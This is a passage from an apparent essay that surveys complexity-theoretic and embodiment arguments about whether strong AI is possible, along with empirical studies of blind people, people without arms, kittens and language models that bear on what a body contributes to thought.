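Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Dr. Ingenia has to learn from human behaviour, but the examples in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern, including patterns no human would produce. The proof shows that no method can learn every such pattern. Showing that no method can learn human behaviour would take a different proof. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people playing chess mostly follow the rules.

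Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things that machines already do. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "recognising photographs", which machines learned to do years ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Learning methods succeed at such tasks because their inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others, happen to suit the data. Similarly, children can learn to act like people from the examples around them because their brains evolved to have suitable biases.

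Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, but he does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. Nobody has a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, and without one it is hard to see how anyone could prove whether it is easy to learn.

### Whether the proof survives the events of October 2026

Even without this gap, the proof would depend on an unproved assumption about which problems are hard. A problem is tractable if some algorithm can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP.

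The puzzle's hardness follows from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which proves that learning programs is NP-hard, using a method that involves random choices. Concluding that the puzzle is intractable also requires assuming that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices and is occasionally wrong. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, implies the more famous P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

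The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that for any algorithm, the exponent would still grow in proportion to n. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis.

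The new algorithms do not refute the assumption behind the proof. They still take longer than any fixed power of n, so 3-SAT has not become tractable. P versus NP remains open, and in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

The refutation weakens one thing that van Rooij and colleagues infer from their theorem, that learning would take an "astronomical" amount of resources for situations of human complexity. NP-hardness alone never implied that, because an NP-hard problem can still be manageable at the sizes people care about. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the main reasons to expect that it wouldn't be. The new algorithms don't help in practice, however. Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the formula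 is far too large to fit in any computer.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses humans to argue against the claim that human-level language is intractable. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP is clearly better than believing in such a coincidence.

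But a selection effect would hide this kind of coincidence. In a large enough universe, an exponentially unlikely event will happen somewhere, and only the places where it happened will have observers. People who use self-sampling alone can accept that without difficulty. Guerzhoy's earlier reply is better because it does not depend on how lucky the Earth was.

### How far the human example reaches

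Humans are proof that matter can be generally intelligent in the form of an animal with a body and a culture. The evolutionary argument does not show that matter could still be generally intelligent without the body or the culture. Natural selection has never acted on minds without bodies, so human evolution provides no evidence about whether such a mind would work.

The human example is also a poor guide to how hard strong AI is to develop. In 2010, Chalmers thought that the main obstacle was software, that nobody had come close to the right algorithms, and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. He accepted both the emulation and evolutionary arguments at the time, but neither gave him a reason to expect it sooner.

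Once a machine has an ability, we no longer need the human example to show that a machine could have it. In 2022, Fortnow's "dream task" for AI was to fill in the details of his informal proofs and check them. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves within five years. Those proofs are better evidence than human mathematicians that a system without a body can do original mathematics. We still need the human example for abilities that no machine has yet shown, but because humans have bodies, it leaves open whether a system without one could have those abilities.

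## The arguments that intelligence needs a body

People who say that intelligence needs a body may mean any of four things:

- Nothing without a body can be intelligent.
- Nothing can become intelligent without a body, though it might lose the body later and stay intelligent.
- Nothing without a body can have human-like intelligence.
- Nothing can act well in the physical world unless it has a body and has practised using it.

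If a machine needs a body to be intelligent, strong AI without a body is impossible. If it needs one only to become intelligent, engineers could train it in a robot and then move the program to a data centre. If a body matters only for human-like intelligence, a machine without one could still achieve as many kinds of goals as people do, in its own way. The claim that a machine needs a body to act is partly trivial, since lifting a cup requires an arm or some other device. But it also implies that a system with no experience of a body would control one badly if connected to it, which is worth testing.

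The word "body" is ambiguous too. Many AI researchers think sensors and motors are enough to count as a body. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, also requires that a system depend on its environment to continue existing, so that what happens there matters to it. No robot yet has a body by that standard.

### Dreyfus on grasping the whole first

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1967 that a computer would need a body to be intelligent, and he expanded the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He started from how people recognise things, arguing that their sense of the whole determines how they perceive the details. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. People hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds, depending on what they expect the speaker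 to mean. Someone who expects water but sips milk tastes neither for a moment, until they guess what is in the glass.

This sense of the whole is vague. Someone who sees the front of a house takes it to have a back, without picturing any particular back. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus called this kind of anticipation a bodily skill. A person has to know how to move their hand over silk to recognise it by touch. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until driving becomes a bodily skill. Such skills also transfer between organs, so a person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or even a glance.

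Dreyfus thought that a digital computer works the other way round. It has to take in each piece of information explicitly or not at all, and then build the whole out of details that already have a fixed meaning. Since he held that all intelligent behaviour depends on recognising patterns, he concluded that no digital computer following programmed rules could be intelligent. Adding wheels and a mechanical arm would not help, because the same kind of program would control them. He allowed that someone might build an artificial agent with a body, using parts sufficiently like those of a human being.

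The technology of the time seemed to support him. He quoted the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, who reported that machines could tell apart somewhere between 20 and 100 sound patterns, but that beyond that "everything goes to pot".

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, attacked Dreyfus's articles before the book came out. Dreyfus had claimed in them that a program trying to understand a sentence gets caught in a circle, because the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context consists of other words. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) answered with the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation determines x or y by itself, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1.

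Programs already used context to settle parts of their input that were unclear at first. An assembler, which turns a programmer's instructions into machine code, can read the whole text once while some names are still undefined and fill in the gaps on a second reading. Adolfo Guzman's program divided line drawings into solid objects. A junction where one edge runs into another, like the letter T, is ambiguous by itself, but the program combined many such clues to interpret the whole scene. Papert accused Dreyfus of declaring a procedure impossible because he could not imagine how it would work.

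He also objected to arguing from how thinking feels. A clear blue sky looks continuous, even though the retina is made of separate cells. So the feeling that we grasp a whole at once is poor evidence of how the brain does it, and even weaker evidence of how a machine would have to do it.

Papert noted that Dreyfus gave two reasons why people outdo computers, their bodies and their special ways of processing information. He chose to concentrate on the second and said little about bodies, but his reply is enough to damage the argument that intelligence needs a body. If a program can use the whole to interpret the parts, it does not need a body to do so, even if people use theirs.

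Papert was right about the logic, but Dreyfus was right that the programs of the time handled context poorly. Even Papert admitted that ambiguity in speech and pictures was a serious problem.

Two of Dreyfus's premises apply to rule-based programs but not to trained neural networks. The first is that a computer must store each fact explicitly. A network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its many connections, few of which correspond to a fact a person could state. The second is that a computer must start from details that are already fixed. A language model represents the word "bank" differently beside "river" than beside "loan", so context helps determine the detail itself. Neural networks, which run on digital computers, can also transcribe speech from people whose voices were not in their training data. Dreyfus's conclusion is therefore false of digital computers in general,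 though it may still hold for programs made of hand-written rules.

Dreyfus's account of movement has lasted better. Two places that are close together in space can take very different movements to reach, which is why nobody scratches their back by extending the movement they use to scratch their ear. He suggested that people learn to reach by waving their arms about, touching something, and repeating the movement, without using any geometry. This is a good reason to think that acting well takes practice with a body, but a much weaker reason to think that proving a theorem does.

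### Robots without a central model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks also distrusted programs built from explicit facts, and he built robots to show what could replace them. A typical robot of the time used its sensors to build a central model of its surroundings, planned with that model, and then moved. This was slow, and the model became wrong if someone moved a chair. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks proposed leaving out the central model and using the world itself as the model. His robots had layers of simple control, each linking sensing to movement. The bottom layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. One robot, Herbert, roamed the offices at MIT collecting drinks cans.

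This argument works well for acting in the physical world, where a robot that can look again needs to remember less. It works less well for tasks like planning next month's deliveries, because the robot cannot yet observe next month's conditions.

Brooks also expected reasoning to be fairly simple once a machine could sense and move, because sensing and moving took far longer to evolve than reasoning did. But our ancestors all had to survive long enough to reproduce, so reasoning could not have evolved first. Engineers can choose a different order, and language models learned to write essays and computer programs without first learning to move around.

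Tan and Jaiswal (2023) base a more recent argument on robots in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*. They argue that even abstract planning must account for physical limits, since a route is useless if the ceiling is too low or the floor cannot bear the robot's weight. They concede that many intellectual abilities need no body, and they count a body in a virtual world as a body. They also argue that, without an agreed test for general intelligence, most researchers will believe it has been achieved only when they see a robot cope with the uncontrolled real world for a long time. Even if they are right about what would convince researchers, that does not show that intelligence requires a body.

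In one of their examples, they say that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately relies on people having eaten bananas of a similar shade. This shows that somebody had to eat the bananas, but not that the person giving the explanation must have eaten one. Most people who know that death caps are poisonous have never tried them.

### Words defined only by other words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer could come to mean anything. In his best-known illustration, a person tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, but every definition leads only to more characters the person cannot read. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) calls this a "simple and powerful intuition pump". *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that Harnad wanted symbols to have meaning for the system itself. The words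 in a book, by contrast, have meaning only for its readers.

Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes how Harnad thought a machine could achieve it. The machine's senses first produce an image-like copy of what is in front of them. The machine then reduces the copy to the features that distinguish one category from another, and attaches a name to the category. Once it has a basic set of names, it can learn the rest by combining them. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from a description.

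This account requires less of a body than people often assume, because it calls for senses but not hunger, and only the basic names need direct contact with the world. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, in which programmers write the symbols and rules, and he hoped to solve the grounding problem by combining symbols with neural networks. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the problem ill-posed for assuming that a mind is a system of such symbols. Others, including *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), still apply the argument to anything that learns from text.

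Harnad's argument is about meaning, and it bears on intelligence only if a system whose symbols mean nothing to it can't reach some goals. Winning at chess isn't one of those goals, because chess programs win even though their symbol for a king means nothing to them.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, tried to show that conversation is such a goal. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page or sounds, from meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers use expressions to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. They argue that a system trained only to predict form cannot learn this relation, because its training data contain the expressions but not the intents.

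In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do. Then a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't give any useful advice.

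The story supports a claim about learning, but that claim does not require a body. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from records of whether a conversation succeeded. They also cite research suggesting that children do not learn a language just by hearing it on television. But even if children need other people's attention to learn, a machine might not, just as it does not need sleep.

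In 2019, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an early language model, the bear question, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice. This is evidence against the prediction that a system trained only on text would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. It is not conclusive, because many current models also learn from images and from the results of running code, and Bender and Koller could say that this extra training supplied the meaning.

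They also argue that more text would not have helped the octopus, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a good predictor does not have to memorise replies. A model that has found the patterns behind millions of conversations can answer questions that nobody has asked before, just as a child who has learned to add can work out sums she has never seen.

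Pure form is also hard to find. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that collections of computer code contain tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to interpret those tests would have "partial grounding". Ordinary writing contains similar pairs, such as recipes followed by comments from people who tried them. If tests can connect code to what it does, these comments should connect recipes, at least slightly, to the food they produce.

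### Only living things find new uses

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that general intelligence needs something that even robots lack. They start from affordances, a term from psychology for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer an agent with goals. For example, a step affords climbing.

1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
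2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only deduce what follows from the categories and rules it already has.
4. So no algorithm can find truly new uses, and none can be generally intelligent.

An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers or crack coconuts on its corners, but someone who knows only that it makes a good paperweight can't infer that it opens coconuts. Roli and colleagues say organisms can discover such uses because they constantly make and repair themselves. An organism has to keep itself going, so some things are good for it and others bad, and this gives it a point of view from which to notice what might help. Jaeger (2023) likewise argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

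Roli and colleagues argue that nothing can be generally intelligent without being alive, or at least self-maintaining. Their argument applies even to robots with sensors and motors. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block to use. The robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no way to determine that this matters more than the block's ability to slide to the left.

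The problem is the third premise. Roli and colleagues admit that a program could find the answer if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They do not count this as discovering a new use, because the answer was already implicit in what the program knew. But a person who had never opened a coconut would probably reason from the same three facts, so either both have discovered a new use or neither has. If neither has, people can often manage without this kind of discovery, and it is strange to require it of general intelligence.

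They also hold that no algorithm can have mathematical insight, and quote Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through dark rooms in search of light switches. AI systems have since made mathematical discoveries, such as the 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026.

Roli and colleagues also argue that an AI's actions never come from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that this history is just memory, and that a language model has gigabytes of it in the connection strengths it learned during training. The commenter seems right about history, but Roli and colleagues care most about whether a system keeps itself in existence, which connection strengths don't do.

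They themselves raise the most awkward objection, which is that an algorithm might imitate an organism so well that no test could distinguish the two. In that case, their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their theory explains more, including how living things repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to accept it, but strong AI is a matter of reaching goals, so an imitation that reached them would count as strong AI.

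### Thinkers without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) defends the possibility of a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense, so a pure thinker would have no experience of a body either.

Chalmers separates a claim about humans from a claim about all possible thinkers. A human with no working senses from birth would very probably never learn to think, and he knows of no such case. It does not follow that no other kind of being could think without senses. Aristotle and Aquinas both held that human thought depends on the senses, but according to Chalmers they also believed that angels think without any.

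He argues that we can coherently imagine an AI that has no senses and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and that what we can coherently imagine is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He then looks for such a reason in five theories, which connect thought to sensory concepts, the environment, tools, the body and action. Each theory has a weak version, that some thoughts depend on the factor in question, and a strong version, that all thoughts do. He finds only the weak versions plausible. The concept of red may well depend on sight, for instance, but it is hard to see why the concept of two would.

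A pure thinker could do mathematics and logic, think "I think, therefore I am", and speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp what red or pain is, and it might lack any concept of walking. It could not think about water or Barack Obama as we do, because nothing would connect it to them. Language would remove that last limit, though the thinker would still not fully understand red. The name "Obama" appears in text partly because of Obama himself, so a thinker that picked up the name from other people could use it to refer to him. This is a direct reply to Harnad's worry, since other speakers can supply the connection to the world.

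Chalmers describes his case as "more of a brisk overview than a decisive argument", and he does not claim that language models think. The case is weakest where it infers that thought without a body is possible because we can imagine it. Someone who believes that thought needs a body will say that we only seem to imagine this, much as people once seemed to imagine perpetual motion machines. The argument also doesn't explain how a pure thinker would come to exist. The medieval philosopher Avicenna imagined a man floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still know that he existed. Avicenna's man came into being fully formed, but a machine has to learn, and it might need a body to learn even if a fully formed being could think without one.

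The limits Chalmers describes support the claim that human-like intelligence needs a body. Pothos and Widdows accept that claim but want a broader concept of intelligence. They point out that even in quantum mechanics, the basic ideas of waves and particles come from things people can see and touch. The theory's most puzzling ideas, such as superposition, have no counterpart in bodily experience. If they are right, a mind without a body might find waves and particles harder to understand than we do, and it might find superposition no stranger than any other idea.

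### What each claim predicts

The four claims lead to different expectations about machines.

| Claim | Arguments for it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Being intelligent requires a body | Dreyfus; Roli and colleagues, who require a self-maintaining one | Systems without bodies fail broad tests, whatever their training |
| Becoming intelligent requires a body | Brooks; Harnad and Bender and Koller, who require contact with the world but not necessarily a body | Systems that learn only from text fall short even on tasks that involve no movement |
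| Human-like intelligence requires a body | Pothos and Widdows; Chalmers, on sensory concepts | Systems without bodies may score as well as people, but they make different mistakes, especially about sensation and movement |
| Acting well requires a body and practice | Dreyfus, on skills; Brooks; Tan and Jaiswal | A system that can describe a physical task perfectly still does it worse than one that has practised |

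Researchers could test whether intelligence always requires a body, or only learning does, by training a system in a robot and then disconnecting it. The system should lose its general abilities in the first case and keep them in the second. Roli and colleagues also predict that a robot which does not maintain itself will find new uses for unfamiliar objects only by luck. Researchers could test this by giving a robot a problem and a set of objects that never appeared together in its training, and comparing its success with that of random attempts.

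Any such comparison has to control for information. A robot that has handled a thousand cups has learned facts about cups that may not be in any book, so it might beat a text-trained system just because it knows more. Chalmers suggests writing out all the image data as text and giving it to a language model. He expects a powerful enough model to do about as well on text tasks as one that received the images directly. If it does, the advantage of the senses came from the information they delivered, but if it still falls behind, sensing contributes something that the same information in words does not.

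## Testing what the body contributes, in people and in machines

Researchers can test what the body contributes to thought by studying people who have lacked a sense or a limb since birth. These people grow up with the same culture and language as everyone else, so if they understand something differently, the missing sense or limb is the likely reason. A language model differs from people in so many ways that it is much harder to tell which difference matters. But someone blind from birth still hears, touches, walks and gets hungry, so studies of such people test only one part of the body at a time. They can't test the absence of a whole body, because everyone has one.

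### What blind people know about colour

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that nobody could explain colour to a blind person, who might learn that marigolds are yellow and take yellow for a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested this idea in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. They asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, the two groups' piles matched closely for shape (0.81) and texture (0.77), but much less for colour (0.35). Sighted people put pigs with flamingos because both are pink, and polar bears with swans because both are white, but blind people made no such piles.

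Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. They know that a bat is a flying mammal, so they expect it to feel like a mammal and be shaped like a bird. This works badly for colour, because closely related animals often have different colours. If blind people instead relied on remembering what sighted people told them, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found the easiest of the three to describe, and worst on shape, which was the hardest, but the reverse was true. In a reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that sighted people's language does not help with typical animal colours. One possible reason is that people seldom mention what everyone around them can see, such as the fact that an elephant is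 grey.

Bedny's group then asked whether blind people understand how colour works, which is different from knowing the colours of particular things. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports experiments with 20 blind and 19 sighted people. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for a banana, while nearly all the sighted ones did. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour, and both were less sure about two books. They also reasoned in the same way about invented objects, such as a green gem that supplies power on an imaginary island. When explaining the colours of natural objects, about a third of each group said that the objects just are the colour they are, and a similar number described a process such as photosynthesis.

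So Locke had it nearly backwards. Bedny says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about which things are yellow.

Blind people's knowledge differs from sighted people's in the details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants both knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people asked to mime a word made gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for things too big or awkward to handle. They gestured just as often for things people pick up, perhaps because they have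 handled objects like bananas but may never have touched a giraffe.

These results show that people can understand a great deal about the visual world without sight, but not that sight contributes nothing when people have it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes evidence that blind people understand unusually complicated sentences better than sighted people do. One explanation is that the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on language instead. If so, losing a sense changes how the whole system works, and blind people may reach the same understanding in a different way.

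### Understanding movements without being able to make them

Some psychologists think that people understand an action by mentally imitating it. In their view, when you watch someone play the guitar, your brain prepares the movements you would need to play it yourself, which helps you recognize what the other person is doing. If this theory is right, people born without arms should have trouble understanding what others do with theirs.

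In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) ran eight experiments with people whose arms had been missing or severely shortened from birth. These people could perceive, predict and remember arm movements as efficiently as anyone else.

The same two psychologists, Vannuscorps and Caramazza, later revised part of this conclusion. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) compared eight people without typical arms with 27 others. In one task, participants watched clips of an actress miming an action, starting with a third of a second and showing a little more each time. Both groups recognised the action about equally early. The groups did differ in another task, in which they saw only 12 moving dots marking an actor's main joints.

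| Actions recognised out of 20 (median) | People born without typical arms | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Arm actions, shown as dots | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions, such as walking backwards, shown as dots | 18 | 17 |

The first column leaves out one participant who also had no legs and did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. When the actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised nearly all of them. Being able to make a movement therefore seems to help people recognise it mainly when the picture is poor. The sample is small, and some of the eight had hands or fingers close to the shoulder, so they had been able to make some arm movements.

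It may also matter whether someone ever had the limb. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone et al., 2020), people judged whether pictures showed a left or right hand. People born with one hand made more errors than two-handed people, and their results also differed from those of people who had lost a hand later. This is some evidence that a person needs a hand to acquire the skill but can keep it without one. Hawking's case suggested the same about movement in general, but judging pictures of hands is a very small part of intelligence.

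### The kittens in the carousel

In the best-known experiment on movement and perception, in 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for some hours each day in a lighted carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around and pulled the other, which rode in a small carriage. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten caused what it saw to change. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow surface under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while those that had ridden showed no sign of noticing it.

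In 1970, Hein and his colleagues tested whether riding in the carriage had just made the kittens timid or sluggish. They covered one of a kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while it rode. The same kitten then passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other.

The result was hard to repeat, however. In 1988, Richard Walk and his colleagues kept the riding kittens interested by having them watch toy cars race round a track. Without walking, these kittens learned to see the drop. Walk concluded that the original riders had been paying too little attention. On this view, walking helps a kitten learn mainly by giving it a reason to look where it is going, and an engineer might find another way to get a machine to attend to the right things.

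Even the riding kittens had bodies and could move their heads, and the experiment tested only whether they could use sight to guide movement. It therefore has little bearing on whether a mind without a body could reason. It does support the claim that acting well takes practice, though there is some doubt about whether the animal must do the practising itself.

### A sentence experiment that failed

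Researchers who think that language depends on the body often cite the action-sentence compatibility effect. Participants hear a sentence such as "Art handed you the pen" and show that it makes sense by moving a hand towards or away from themselves. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak found that people responded faster when they moved in the direction the sentence described. The difference was 155 milliseconds in a group of 35 people who took about 1.8 seconds to respond. This finding suggested that people understand such sentences partly by preparing to move.

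Both of them later joined an attempt to repeat the finding in 18 laboratories. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, analysed the results of 1,278 people. They had said beforehand that they would treat any effect under 50 milliseconds as negligible. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the average effect was almost exactly zero. Among native English speakers, the uncertainty was only about 10 milliseconds, or about half a per cent of the response time.

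*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a paper by researchers sympathetic to embodiment, objects that the procedure was complicated and points out that the results in most laboratories had two peaks, as if matching directions sped some people up and slowed others down. That is possible, but the original theory predicted only the speeding up. A new theory would have to predict who will slow down, because otherwise it could explain almost any result that averages to zero.

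Morey and colleagues warn against reading too much into the failure, because they tested only one version of the experiment and brain scans also show motor activity while people listen to language. But neither the motor activity nor the effect, if it were real, would show that language needs the body. Many people move their lips when they read but can usually read just as well without doing so. To find out whether the motor system is necessary, researchers have to study people who lack part of it, as Vannuscorps and Caramazza did.

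### Giving language models the same questions

Researchers can also put the questions to a system with no senses. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* sets out the reasoning: if a model trained only on text represents concepts the same way as a system with senses, there is little reason to say the senses matter to those concepts.

In 2025, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours served a purpose for only one object in each pair. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for the objects for which many colours served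 a purpose.

The detailed answers matched less well. A typical sighted person's answers correlated at 0.72 with the average answers of other sighted people, and a typical blind person's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 with those of both groups. When Hauptman and colleagues looked at the difference in colours within each pair, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with the blind participants (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted ones (0.23). This is consistent with people learning most of this knowledge from language and some of the rest from sight, though 30 pairs are too few to be sure.

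The explanations are harder to interpret. A sighted participant said fairy tale books were colourful because the ones at home were, while a blind participant said colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation of its answer about manuals referred to "most I've seen", although it had never seen one. It had learned how people explain such judgements, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

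Xu and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They took human ratings of about 4,400 words, from two earlier projects with 829 and 3,500 participants, and had several language models rate the same words. The raters judged, for instance, how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it by touch, and how much it involves the legs. Models agreed with people best on qualities that have little to do with the senses, less well on sensory ones, and worst on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities.

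Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see this as a powerful way to separate what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses and movement. The ordering fits the idea that text leaves out what people learn through their bodies. But it also fits another explanation: people write a great deal about whether things are pleasant and very little about how much things involve the legs, so a model may have had less text about the legs to learn from.

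A later result favours this second explanation, at least in part. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues, who trained models further on some of the human ratings of sensation and movement. The models improved substantially, although the training gave them only more information about what people report, not a body or senses. One could object that the models only learned to imitate the ratings, and that ratings capture little of a concept anyway, since a model can know that "kick" involves the legs without being able to kick.

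### What a child sees

LeCun argues that text will never be enough. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A large language model might train on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about 3 bytes each, that also comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes.

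LeCun concludes from comparisons like this that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence, and says "We need the real world" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that trains AI on video.

If the two totals are equal, though, the model has had as much data as the child. The comparison shows only that vision, like text, is a plentiful source of data. Whether text can teach what vision teaches depends on what the bytes contain, which a byte count doesn't measure. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes by LeCun's method, more than most people read in a lifetime, and learns almost nothing from them. LeCun could answer that repetition is useful, because a learner discovers that cups fall and that people still exist behind doors by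 seeing such things again and again. That is a good answer, but it concerns the kind of data rather than the amount.

Blind children are a more serious difficulty for the argument. In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind girl who at four knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that only eyes can perceive it. She was as old as the child in LeCun's example but had received none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. Her other senses could not have made up the difference. LeCun gets his 2 megabytes a second by assuming that about two million nerve fibres from the eyes each carry one byte a second. The ears have some 60,000 fibres and touch perhaps a few hundred thousand, so on the same assumptions a blind child receives less than a quarter of the data a sighted child does.

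A child can evidently become intelligent with much less data than LeCun's figure suggests. But Kelli could still drop a cup and hear it break, so her case doesn't rule out his broader idea that a learner needs some contact with the physical world.

### What a child hears

A four-year-old has heard perhaps 20 million words, and a large language model trains on about a million times as many. Fellous and colleagues suggest that infants can learn language from so few words because they have bodies and other people to interact with.

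There are other possible reasons. Evolution may have given children brains with suitable built-in biases, and adults adjust what they say to what a child seems to understand. Sight, at least, cannot be the main reason, because blind children learn to talk too.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, addresses part of the question by having entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the early teens. One track in 2024 let entrants add images to the text, but no entry in that track did better than the organisers' baseline models. The images should have helped if sensory data were what makes children efficient learners. The best entry overall combined two ways of predicting missing words, which improved the learning method without changing the data.

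This counts against the idea that any sensory data will close the gap. It is weaker evidence about bodies, because still pictures with captions are very different from a child's experience. A child chooses where to look, drops things to see what happens, and gets an answer when she points at a dog.

### Mathematics without a body

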